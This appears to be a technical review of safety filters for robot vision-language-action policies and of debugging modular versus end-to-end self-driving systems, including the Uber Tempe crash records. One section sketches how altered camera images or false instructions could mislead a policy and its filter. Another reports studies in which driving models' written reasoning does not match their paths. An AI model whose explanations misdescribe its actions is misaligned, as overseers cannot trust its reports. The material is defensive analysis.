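Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents collisions under certain assumptions. In their simulations with rotation, the robot still hit something in 31% of trials, and the assumptions failed in many of those trials.

### The assumptions in AEGIS's proof

The theorem assumes that the software identifies the right hazard and keeps all of it when cleaning up the depth measurements. One ellipsoid must then completely enclose the obstacle, and another must enclose the gripper. If $G$ is the space that the gripper occupies, $O$ is the obstacle, and $E_G$ and $E_O$ are the two ellipsoids, the argument is

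$$G\subseteq E_G,\quad O\subseteq E_O,\quad E_G\cap E_O=\varnothing\quad\Rightarrow\quad G\cap O=\varnothing$$

The quadratic program enforces only the third condition. If part of the obstacle sticks out of its ellipsoid, the gripper can hit that part even while the filter keeps the ellipsoids apart.

AEGIS guards against only one obstacle. If a milk carton and a wine glass both stand near the robot's path and AEGIS's vision-language model selects the carton, the filter does not limit movement towards the glass. The theorem still holds because it does not cover the glass. Adding a constraint for every object on the table would fix this, but the filter would then have to leave out the objects the robot is supposed to touch.

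The ellipsoids can also be too small. Discarding the outermost 20% of an object's measured points could remove most of a frying pan's handle. The gripper's ellipsoid doesn't grow when the robot picks up a long spoon, so the spoon can sweep a glass off the table while the gripper stays clear of it. The forearm and elbow have no ellipsoid.

These errors won't show up in the filter's own records. Hu and colleagues plot the barrier $h$ as the robot approaches an obstacle, and it stays positive, which confirms that the quadratic program works. But the software calculates $h$ from the estimated ellipsoids, so $h$ could stay positive even if the real obstacle were 10 cm away from its ellipsoid and the gripper had knocked it over.

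### Guarding more of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS to more of the arm. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and adds a constraint for each to the quadratic program, but it does not cover the elbow or upper arm.

The VLA commands only the gripper's motion, so the filter has to predict how the other parts will follow. If $u$ is the commanded gripper motion, $J_{ee}$ relates joint velocities to gripper motion, and $J_k$ does the same for guarded part $k$, the prediction is

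$$v_k=J_kJ_{ee}^{+}u$$

The pseudoinverse $J_{ee}^{+}$ gives the smallest joint velocities that produce $u$. An arm with seven joints can produce the same gripper motion in many ways, and if the low-level controller uses a different one, the forearm can move differently from the prediction.

In 1,600 simulated trials with stationary obstacles, guarding all five parts instead of only the gripper reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. Task completion fell from 65.6% to 61.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the simulator supplied exact obstacle positions, guarding all five parts reduced the collision rate from 21.9% to 14.4%. Better perception could therefore lower the 25.2% collision rate by about 11 percentage points, but the other 14 points have different causes.

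The robot may not have touched the hazard in some of these collisions. The benchmark records a collision when the hazard moves more than a millimetre, whatever pushed it. In a second set of tests, most of them with moving hazards, the robot had touched the hazard in 82% of the collisions recorded without the filter but only 48% of those recorded with it. In many of the other cases, an object the robot was carrying or a third object may have pushed the hazard.

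In the second set of tests, the filter followed the hazard by tracking small patches of the camera image. It cut the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the safe success rate from 29.4% to 50.4%. Tracking matters because the filter kept only 28% of its benefit when the hazard moved 5 cm after the filter had fixed its estimate of the hazard's position. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it.

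Agarwal and Raghunathan describe the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. When no command satisfies all the constraints, their software records the problem and carries out the VLA's original command unfiltered. A fallback such as a controlled stop would usually be better, though stopping can be dangerous if an object is moving towards the arm.

Averages can also hide errors. In 6 of 624 trials, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with the correct name, so Agarwal and Raghunathan found the error only when they looked at individual objects.

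### When the policy and the checker miss the same object

A checker is most valuable when it catches the policy's mistakes, so its average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the checker misses 1 in 100 dangerous commands. If the misses are independent of the policy's errors, a dangerous command reaches the motors once every 100,000 hours.

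Now suppose that 20% of the dangerous commands come from an object that neither component detects, such as a glass door. The checker misses all of these and 1% of the rest. If $r$ is the rate of dangerous commands, $s$ is the fraction from shared errors and $m$ is the miss rate for the others, the failure rate is

$$r\,[\,s+(1-s)\,m\,]=\frac{0.2+0.8\times0.01}{1000}=\frac{0.208}{1000}\ \text{per hour}$$

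This is one failure in about 4,800 hours, about 21 times as often as in the independent case. Improving the checker on the objects it can already detect hardly helps:

| Dangerous commands from shared errors | Hours per failure if the checker misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Hours per failure if it misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1% | about 50,000 | about 99,000 |
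| 5% | about 17,000 | about 20,000 |
| 20% | about 4,800 | about 5,000 |

Even a 1% share of common errors cuts the time between failures in half for the weaker checker, and by a factor of about 100 for the stronger one. Engineers would have to know this share quite precisely to claim a low failure rate, and ordinary tests of the checker don't measure it. Tests that use artificial commands aimed at visible obstacles will reveal the 1% miss rate, but they won't include the glass door. Engineers need to test the checker on the policy's own mistakes, but at one mistake per 1,000 hours, collecting 30 would take 30,000 hours of operation. Simulation is faster, but it may not reproduce how glass affects a real sensor.

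Engineers can reduce the fraction of errors that the checker shares with the policy by giving the checker different sensors, different training data or a different way of detecting obstacles. Each option adds cost, so it is tempting to reuse what the policy has already computed.

### A filter that uses the policy's attention

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, reuse part of the VLA's computation to identify the object that the robot is trying to reach. Transformer networks such as VLAs contain "attention heads", which weight different parts of the image when computing an action. One head in π0.5 consistently gave most weight to the current target. Their filter, KNOWS, works as follows:

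1. A separate network outlines every movable object in the camera image, and depth measurements give each object's position.
2. The software adds up the head's attention to each object over recent images and divides it by the object's size in the image.
3. If one object has a clear lead, the filter treats it as the target and lets the gripper touch it. Every other object counts as an obstacle.
4. If there is no clear leader, all objects count as obstacles.
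5. A quadratic program corrects the command, or stops the arm if it finds no solution.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, while the vision-language model that names the hazard in Agarwal and Raghunathan's system takes about 1.1 seconds on a laptop, which is too long to run for every command. KNOWS still needs its own object detector and depth data, so reading the attention replaces only part of the extra perception.

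Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. Averaged over four groups of tasks with moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced collisions from 71% to 27% and raised the safe success rate from 26% to 56%. With stationary obstacles, the fixed filter did slightly better, at 59% safe success compared with 57% for KNOWS. Updating the obstacles' positions was clearly worthwhile, but a separate tracker like Agarwal and Raghunathan's can also do this without the VLA's attention.

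KNOWS is partly independent of the policy. If the VLA ignores a bottle in its path, the separate detector can still find the bottle and the filter can steer around it. But if the instruction mentions a cup and the VLA reaches for a wine glass by mistake, its attention will probably be on the glass, so the filter will remove the glass from the list of obstacles and let the gripper hit it. A model that read the instruction separately might have kept the glass on the list. In the calculation above, every confident mistake about the target adds to the shared fraction $s$. Cui and colleagues found VLAs making stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object when several looked alike.

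Park and colleagues also tested whether attention predicts success. In 80 trials of long tasks, they measured how strongly the head focused on the correct object early in the trial. When they compared a successful trial with a failed one, the focus was stronger in the successful trial 89% of the time. They point out that a better policy should therefore produce a better filter. By the same reasoning, the filter will tend to receive its worst information when the policy is failing. We can't infer the size of $s$ from the 89% figure, because the trials measured failure at the task and the attention didn't control the filter during them.

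Engineers could restore some independence by using a separate model to identify the target at the start. The filter would then exempt an object only if both that model and the VLA's attention identify it as the target.

### Hazards that distance doesn't describe

A robot can also cause harm without hitting anything. Suppose that it carries a cylindrical cup with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim. The liquid reaches the rim when

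$$\tan\theta=\frac{1}{4},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta\approx14^\circ$$

If the liquid is 3 cm below the rim, the robot can tilt the cup by about 37 degrees before it spills. A steady sideways acceleration has the same effect as a tilt, so a fuller cup spills at about 2.5 m/s². A program could easily limit tilt and acceleration, but it would have to know how full the cup is, because the same command can be safe with one cup and spill another. The distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't affect whether either cup spills.

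Handing someone a knife is harder to check. A filter that keeps the gripper away from people would prevent the handover, while one that permits it could let the robot hand over the knife blade first. A rule could require the blade to point away from the person, but the software would have to recognise the knife, tell the blade from the handle, and work out that the robot is handing it over. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists similar hazards, including making a stack unstable, grasping an object from an unsafe side and placing something heavy on a fragile surface.

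Some instructions are themselves dangerous, so developers can also check them before the robot moves. Cui and colleagues gave two models images paired with unsafe instructions and recorded how often each model refused. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those that required it to predict a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP, which uses explicit reasoning, refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. The test included only unsafe instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

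### Harm from a sequence of allowed commands

Most filters test one command against the current state of the machine. Suppose a kitchen robot is allowed to store a metal bowl in a microwave and to press the start button. Each movement can satisfy every limit on speed, force and distance, but together they can start a fire. A filter can prevent this only if its description of the state includes the metal inside the microwave.

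Looking further ahead helps only with consequences that the filter's model includes. A predictive filter with a two-second horizon can detect that a gripper will hit a cup, but not that someone may trip an hour later over the box the robot has left on the stairs. A car can enter a level crossing at a safe speed, keep a safe distance from the queue ahead, and still stop on the tracks. A distance rule alone wouldn't prevent this, but a rule that requires free space beyond the crossing would.

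Tabbara and colleagues tested whether a filter could enforce a required order. A simulated arm had to stack coloured blocks, but its basic controller always reached for the nearest one, which at the start was never the right one. At each stage, the filter received an instruction such as "grasp the red cube" and used camera images to guide the arm. With three blocks, the arm grasped the right blocks in order in 80% of trials and completed the stack in 52%. With four, the figures were 64% and 0%. These results are promising for the choice of block, but the filter did not keep track of the order itself, and other software had to tell it which stage the task had reached.

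### Learning the safe set from images

Latent safety filters learn from examples of failure, so nobody has to write a formula for a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced them for hazards such as spilling, breaking and toppling. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers. A second network predicts how an action $a$ will change $z$. Together they form a world model, $f_z(z,a)$.
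2. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and another network learns a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures.
3. The software uses the world model to learn which states could still avoid failure. In its simplest form, the safety value is

$$V(z)=\min\Big(\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f_z(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

A negative $V$ means that no action can prevent failure, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but here neural networks have learned the state, the motion and the failure set.

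Early versions switched to a learned recovery policy when a command looked unsafe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that this prevented spills but often stopped the robot from doing its job. One reason was that the failure score worked like a yes-or-no classifier, giving almost the same value to a comfortably safe state and one close to failure. They trained the score to change more gradually and included the task policy's actions when training the safety value. Their filter tests thousands of possible actions in about 10 milliseconds. From those that keep the safety value from falling too fast, it chooses the one closest to the policy's action.

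They tested it on a real arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, so it spilled often by design. Each row covers 60 trials from three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the recovery policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

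A geometric filter could not have done this without a way to represent a soft bag and its loose contents. But 60 trials without a spill are consistent with a true spill rate of almost 5%, and all 60 used the same task.

Other researchers want to let users change the constraint without training a new filter. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of the condition to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues use written constraints, with less success so far. In a simulated pick-and-place task, their image-based filter reduced collisions with the named obstacles from 76% to 46% of trials, but task completion fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the robot removed 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. In a separate test where the robot moved straight towards a named obstacle, the pick-and-place filter let it collide in 26% of trials with familiar objects and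 52% with new ones.

Vision-language models aren't yet a reliable source of failure labels either. On 250 images with failures and 250 without, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy but detected only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also raised false alarms on 64.4% of the images without failures. At one check per second, Gemini's false-alarm rate of 4.8% would produce a false alarm about every 21 seconds.

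Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a formal guarantee because their state, motion model and safety values are learned. The filter's inequality may hold exactly even when $V$ is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how this can happen when the training data contain no examples of the robot entering a dangerous region. The world model can then "hallucinate" a safe future, and the filter will approve a command that leads to failure.

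The errors are also harder to inspect. An engineer can draw an ellipsoid over the camera image and see that it's 5 cm too far left, but can't spot a wrong value in a list of hundreds of learned numbers this way. Nakamura and colleagues' filter also uses the same camera images as the policy, so glare can cause errors in both. Tabbara and colleagues use π0.5's network as the filter's encoder. This could create shared errors if π0.5 also controlled the robot, but they tested the filter with simpler controllers, so their results don't measure this problem.

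Developers can use both types of filter, with the learned filter correcting the command first and a geometric filter correcting it last. The final command then satisfies the geometric constraint whatever the learned filter outputs. The geometric filter's correction might cause a spill that the learned filter had prevented, so the software should check the final command again and stop the arm gently if it can't find a command that satisfies both filters.

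### Manipulated images and instructions

An attacker can cause errors deliberately. A false instruction, misleading text placed in the scene or an altered camera image could make a VLA choose a harmful action. A separate filter doesn't need to detect the manipulation to stop some of the resulting commands:

| Resulting command | Check that could stop it | What must still be correct |
|---|---|---|
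| Move a joint too far or too fast | Range clamp or rate limit | Joint measurements and the stored limits |
| Swing the gripper into a bottle | Geometric filter | The bottle's position and size |
| Drive across a road edge | Map check | The map and the car's estimated position |
| Hand over the wrong medicine | Check of the object against a trusted request | The request and the identification of the medicine |

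The simplest limits are the hardest to bypass with misleading camera input. For example, openpilot's steering and acceleration limits would still apply if a false lane marking misled the driving model, but they would also allow a gentle turn towards a wall.

Geometric filters protect against more, but they depend on sensors that the policy may also use. If an attacker alters the shared camera image to remove a bottle, the VLA may move the arm through the bottle and the filter may have no obstacle to avoid. A false instruction could have the same effect in AEGIS, which gives the written instruction to the model that names the hazard. The instruction could both redirect the arm and change which object the filter guards. With KNOWS, an instruction to pick up a fragile object would probably draw the VLA's attention to that object and remove its protection.

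The earlier calculation is little reassurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose situations at random. A checker that misses 1 dangerous command in 100 may miss the same one every time, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. A separate lidar or depth sensor makes the attack harder if the filter can stop the machine when the sensors disagree. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can also stop the arm when every camera has missed the obstacle, but only after the arm has touched it.

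## Do inspectable interfaces make faults easier to find and safety easier to show?

An interface can be useful even if no filter reads it, because software can log every value that passes through it. After a failure, engineers can use the log to look for the component that went wrong.

### Tracing a late brake

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped van at 15 m/s. It starts braking 12 metres from the van, at 7 m/s², and hits it at about 27 km/h. The engineers examine the moment when the car was 50 metres away. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from there would have stopped it 5 metres short of the van.

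| Interface | Logged value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Perception to prediction | Van 50 m ahead, stationary | The same |
| Prediction to planning | Van will pull away within a second | Van will stay where it is |
| Planning to controller | Hold 15 m/s | Slow down at 2.5 m/s² |
| Controller to brakes | No braking | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |

Three of the four values are wrong, and the first of these is the prediction. Holding speed would have been a reasonable plan if the van had been about to leave, and the controller carried out the plan it received. To confirm that the wrong prediction caused the late braking, the engineers replace it with the correct one, rerun the planner and controller with everything else unchanged, and see whether the car brakes in time.

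Engineers can correct the wrong prediction in the crash log and rerun the planner. If the new plan slows the car in time, the wrong prediction is enough to explain the crash. If the new plan still holds 15 m/s, the planner has a fault of its own, which the bad prediction had hidden. The engineers can also put the wrong prediction into the log of a drive where the car stopped properly. If they have found the right cause, the car should brake late in the rerun.

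The earliest wrong value isn't always the cause. For example, perception might have measured the van's width 10 cm too narrow, but correcting the width would leave the plan unchanged, so the search for the cause would continue. A value can also be correct but late. If the brakes respond 0.4 seconds after the request, the car covers another 6 metres, and only timestamps will show the delay.

The method needs a simulator once the corrected car brakes earlier than it did in the log, because its cameras would then have recorded different images. It also works only if the planner depends on the logged prediction, and the planner may not if learned features can bypass that prediction.

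A monolithic network has no intermediate values to log or replace. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden says that finding a fault in an end-to-end system is "just short of impossible". Koopman wants a middle layer that people can "wiretap".

### What the logs revealed about the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the system's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

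| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
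| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, and neither they nor the software reported a failure. The fault was in how the system used its classification of her. Whenever the label changed, the prediction software discarded the object's earlier positions. It then treated an unknown object as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The software therefore kept discarding the positions that would have shown the woman walking steadily across the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

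The log also makes it possible to estimate when the car could still have stopped. The system capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Stopping from the car's speed of about 20 m/s within those limits takes roughly 42 metres. The car was still more than 45 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop.

The system finally detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system was supposed to use the second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over, but it didn't alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case, the system was designed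 to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay but keeping the 5 m/s³ jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed only to 50 or 55 km/h. With immediate braking and the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives an impact speed between 35 and 40 km/h.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three, assuming that the sensors worked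 perfectly.

The crash supports both sides of the argument about interfaces. Investigators could identify the discarded positions and the one-second delay because the system recorded labels, predictions and plans separately. But the interfaces were badly designed, since prediction relied on an unstable label and nobody had specified how two braking systems should share one set of brakes. A planner with direct access to the sensor history might have detected that the object was moving sideways, whatever its label.

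The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and names Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor, so neither lesson is its main explanation. The records helped only after someone had died, although Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. To find a fault in a log, someone has to examine the right part of it.

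Uber later replayed the crash data through newer software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that the new version classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer suppressed braking, and included other changes. The replay suggests that Uber had fixed the problem, but it can't show which changes mattered, as changing one rule at a time would have done. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on priority rules for the brakes, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

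### Probes and replays at Tesla

Elluswamy rejects separate modules because they lose information, but in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) he says that a single network can still be debugged because engineers can attach "all kinds of probes". One reconstructs the surroundings in three dimensions from the same network that controls the car, so an engineer can check whether the network has represented a vehicle in the right place. Another produces written reasoning, such as that a detour sign means the car must turn left. The car can skip these outputs while driving to save time.

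Tesla also replays old failures in a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next images on all eight cameras from the current images and the car's actions. In one recording, a Tesla drove too close to a person walking a dog, and the driver intervened. When engineers ran a newer driving network in a simulation of the scene, the network steered farther away. Engineers can also add new hazards to ordinary recordings.

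This replay tests whether a failure has gone away, which is the last step in tracing a fault, but it doesn't identify the cause. It can also give a false pass if the simulator leaves out whatever confused the original network. The simulated dog scene lacked a stop sign from the recording, though Elluswamy considers the sign unimportant there. Engineers could check for such omissions by running the old network in the simulator first. If it fails again, the simulation probably contains the cause. If it fails in only 30% of runs, one good run by the new network is weak evidence of improvement, but an unimproved network would have ten good runs in a row only about 3% of the time.

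The probes are a harder problem because the steering need not depend on these auxiliary outputs. If a reconstruction is correct but the manoeuvre is bad, engineers might conclude that perception worked and planning failed, even though the steering may have relied on different features.

Researchers have found readable information inside such networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a planner that uses one camera. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. When they edited the images, some features responded consistently to the colour of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. An add-on that used these features reduced errors in choosing a trajectory by 3.44%. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for a driving model's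 predictions about surrounding vehicles and relates errors in those predictions to the model's planning. That could give engineers something like the prediction row in the late-braking log.

Editing an image can show that a feature responds to a stop sign. Testing whether the car brakes because of that feature requires changing the feature while keeping the image the same, which applies the substitution test inside the network.

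### Does the stated reasoning drive the car?

Written reasoning is easier to test this way, because researchers can edit the text and watch the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models that write out their reasons before they produce a path. For instance, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", kept the camera images the same, and let the model compute a new path. Any rewording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

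$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},a_{\text{original}})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In a separate test, they left the reasoning unedited and checked whether the path ended on the side named in the text.

| Model | Shift after deleting the text | Shift after rewriting the decision | Shift after blanking the cameras | Paths that ended on the stated side |
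|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA's text nearly always matched its path, yet changing the text barely moved the path. The camera images and driving instructions probably determined both. An engineer who saw only that they matched would have overestimated how much the reasoning affected the path.

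Alpamayo-1.5 reacted most strongly to edits that changed the meaning of its text. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average. Manalu and colleagues consider this effect weak because it is only a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras, but that is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras has lost nearly all its input. It is more worrying that the direction stated in the unedited text matched the path in fewer than half of the cases. The measure may exaggerate the mismatch, because it would count a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right as an error. But the median end points for "left" and "right" were only 1 cm apart, so the stated direction carried almost no information about where the car went.

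Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that were listed as reasons in the models' output. The new reasoning no longer included those objects, but the new path didn't always follow the new reasoning. An explanation can therefore describe the scene correctly but not match the action.

Other studies support the same conclusion, with weaker evidence. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which parts of a scene affected the car and found almost no correlation ($r=-0.1$) between a model's score and the accuracy of its trajectories. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.5. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons on one scene, and its path stayed the same. This fits poorly with the average shift that Manalu and colleagues measured, but a single scene can easily be an exception.

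Training can apparently improve a model's driving without improving its explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The later version often produced better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. Foutter and colleagues then used a learned critic to reward reasoning that fits the scene, the intended manoeuvre and the path. The resulting model scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than with existing alignment training, and 18% higher than with training on path error alone. It also responded 1.6 times as much to rare changes in the scene as a leading existing model. They acknowledge that a model could pass all the critic's checks while computing its action in a way its reasoning doesn't describe.

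The doubt is even greater when a car doesn't generate the reasoning while driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model trained on written reasoning may keep the performance gain but lose the link between reasons and actions. Tesla hasn't published an intervention test of its probes, so outsiders can't tell whether the probes have this problem.

### What separate tests of modules leave out

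Understanding AI lists validation among Waymo's reasons for keeping modules. If engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the sensor module has found them all. This test is easy to repeat, and a failure shows immediately which component to repair. However, *MAP* (2025) points out that developers of end-to-end models rarely check decoded maps for correctness, so a readable output doesn't help much unless someone tests it.

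A good score shows only that a module works on the test's inputs and by the test's measure. Planner tests often use unrealistically clean inputs. According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), work on the nuPlan benchmark gives rule-based planners perfect information about the scene. A planner can score well with perfect information and still fail when a pedestrian's detected position jumps around or her label changes every half second.

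An average score can also hide the errors that matter to the next module. Suppose perception classifies an object ten times a second and is right 95% of the time, while prediction needs ten correct labels in a row. If the errors occur at random, all ten labels are correct only $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the time. If the same number of errors comes in one long burst, ten in a row are correct almost 95% of the time, so the car could behave very differently with the same perception score.

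Some faults don't belong to any one module. Volvo's brakes and Uber's driving system couldn't operate together, but each could have passed its own tests. Module tests also can't reveal a missing requirement, such as how to treat people who cross away from a crosswalk. Engineers need to test the whole car to find these problems, and must repeat many of those tests after replacing a module. In Yoshida's article, Koopman goes further and says that a Waymo with a pure end-to-end design would be "a completely different vehicle". He says any claim that the old safety data carried over would be suspect.

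### What standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The safety case needs evidence for each claim and an independent assessment. The standard doesn't require separate modules or a particular kind of sensor. If a system has good interfaces, its developer can use module tests as part of the evidence. The developer of a monolithic network has to rely more on simulation, road tests and independent safety mechanisms.

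UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, both require manufacturers to document how the system works, show how they manage safety and pass tests. A draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving would also require a safety case. None of these rules requires a modular or a monolithic architecture.

The UN and EU rules also require data recording, but mainly of events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, or an emergency manoeuvre. In the Tempe crash, such a record would have shown that the system was active and that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not the changing labels or the discarded positions. Records kept for regulators can establish who or what was driving, but finding the fault usually takes much more detailed logs.

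Carmakers that buy a driving system from another company face the same difficulty. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a people carrier by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters' Shirouzu in July 2026 that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Wayve's engine produces a map of safe paths, which could be useful evidence if Wayve can show that the car's actions depend on it.

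### Why crash records can't settle the question

Comparing how often Waymo's and Tesla's cars crash would not settle these arguments, because the companies' figures cover different levels of human supervision. Elluswamy says that Teslas travel at least twice as far between collisions with Full Self-Driving as with manual driving, both on and off the highway, but that figure covers mostly cars that a person supervises. Waymo, whose driverless service has nobody behind the wheel, reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers.

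Supervision alone can make the two figures incomparable. Suppose a supervised system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000, so it crashes once every million km. A driverless system that makes one dangerous mistake every million km, and always crashes when it does, has the same crash rate although it makes mistakes a thousandth as often. Drivers also choose when to switch a supervised system on, and may take over on the roads where it does worst.

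Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin without a person supervising inside, which removes one difference from Waymo, but others remain. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo told Axios that its models could see far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more removed. If that is right, Waymo's cars could be safer than Tesla's even if they used Tesla's architecture. The companies also drive in different places and compare themselves with different groups of human drivers. US regulators require companies to report many more minor crashes for automated driving systems than for driver-assistance systems, so the official counts don't cover the same events.

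A fair comparison would use the same car, sensors, maps, training data and routes for both architectures, so that only the interfaces differ. Neither company has published such a test. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop, but told Shirouzu that he wouldn't call either technology safer.
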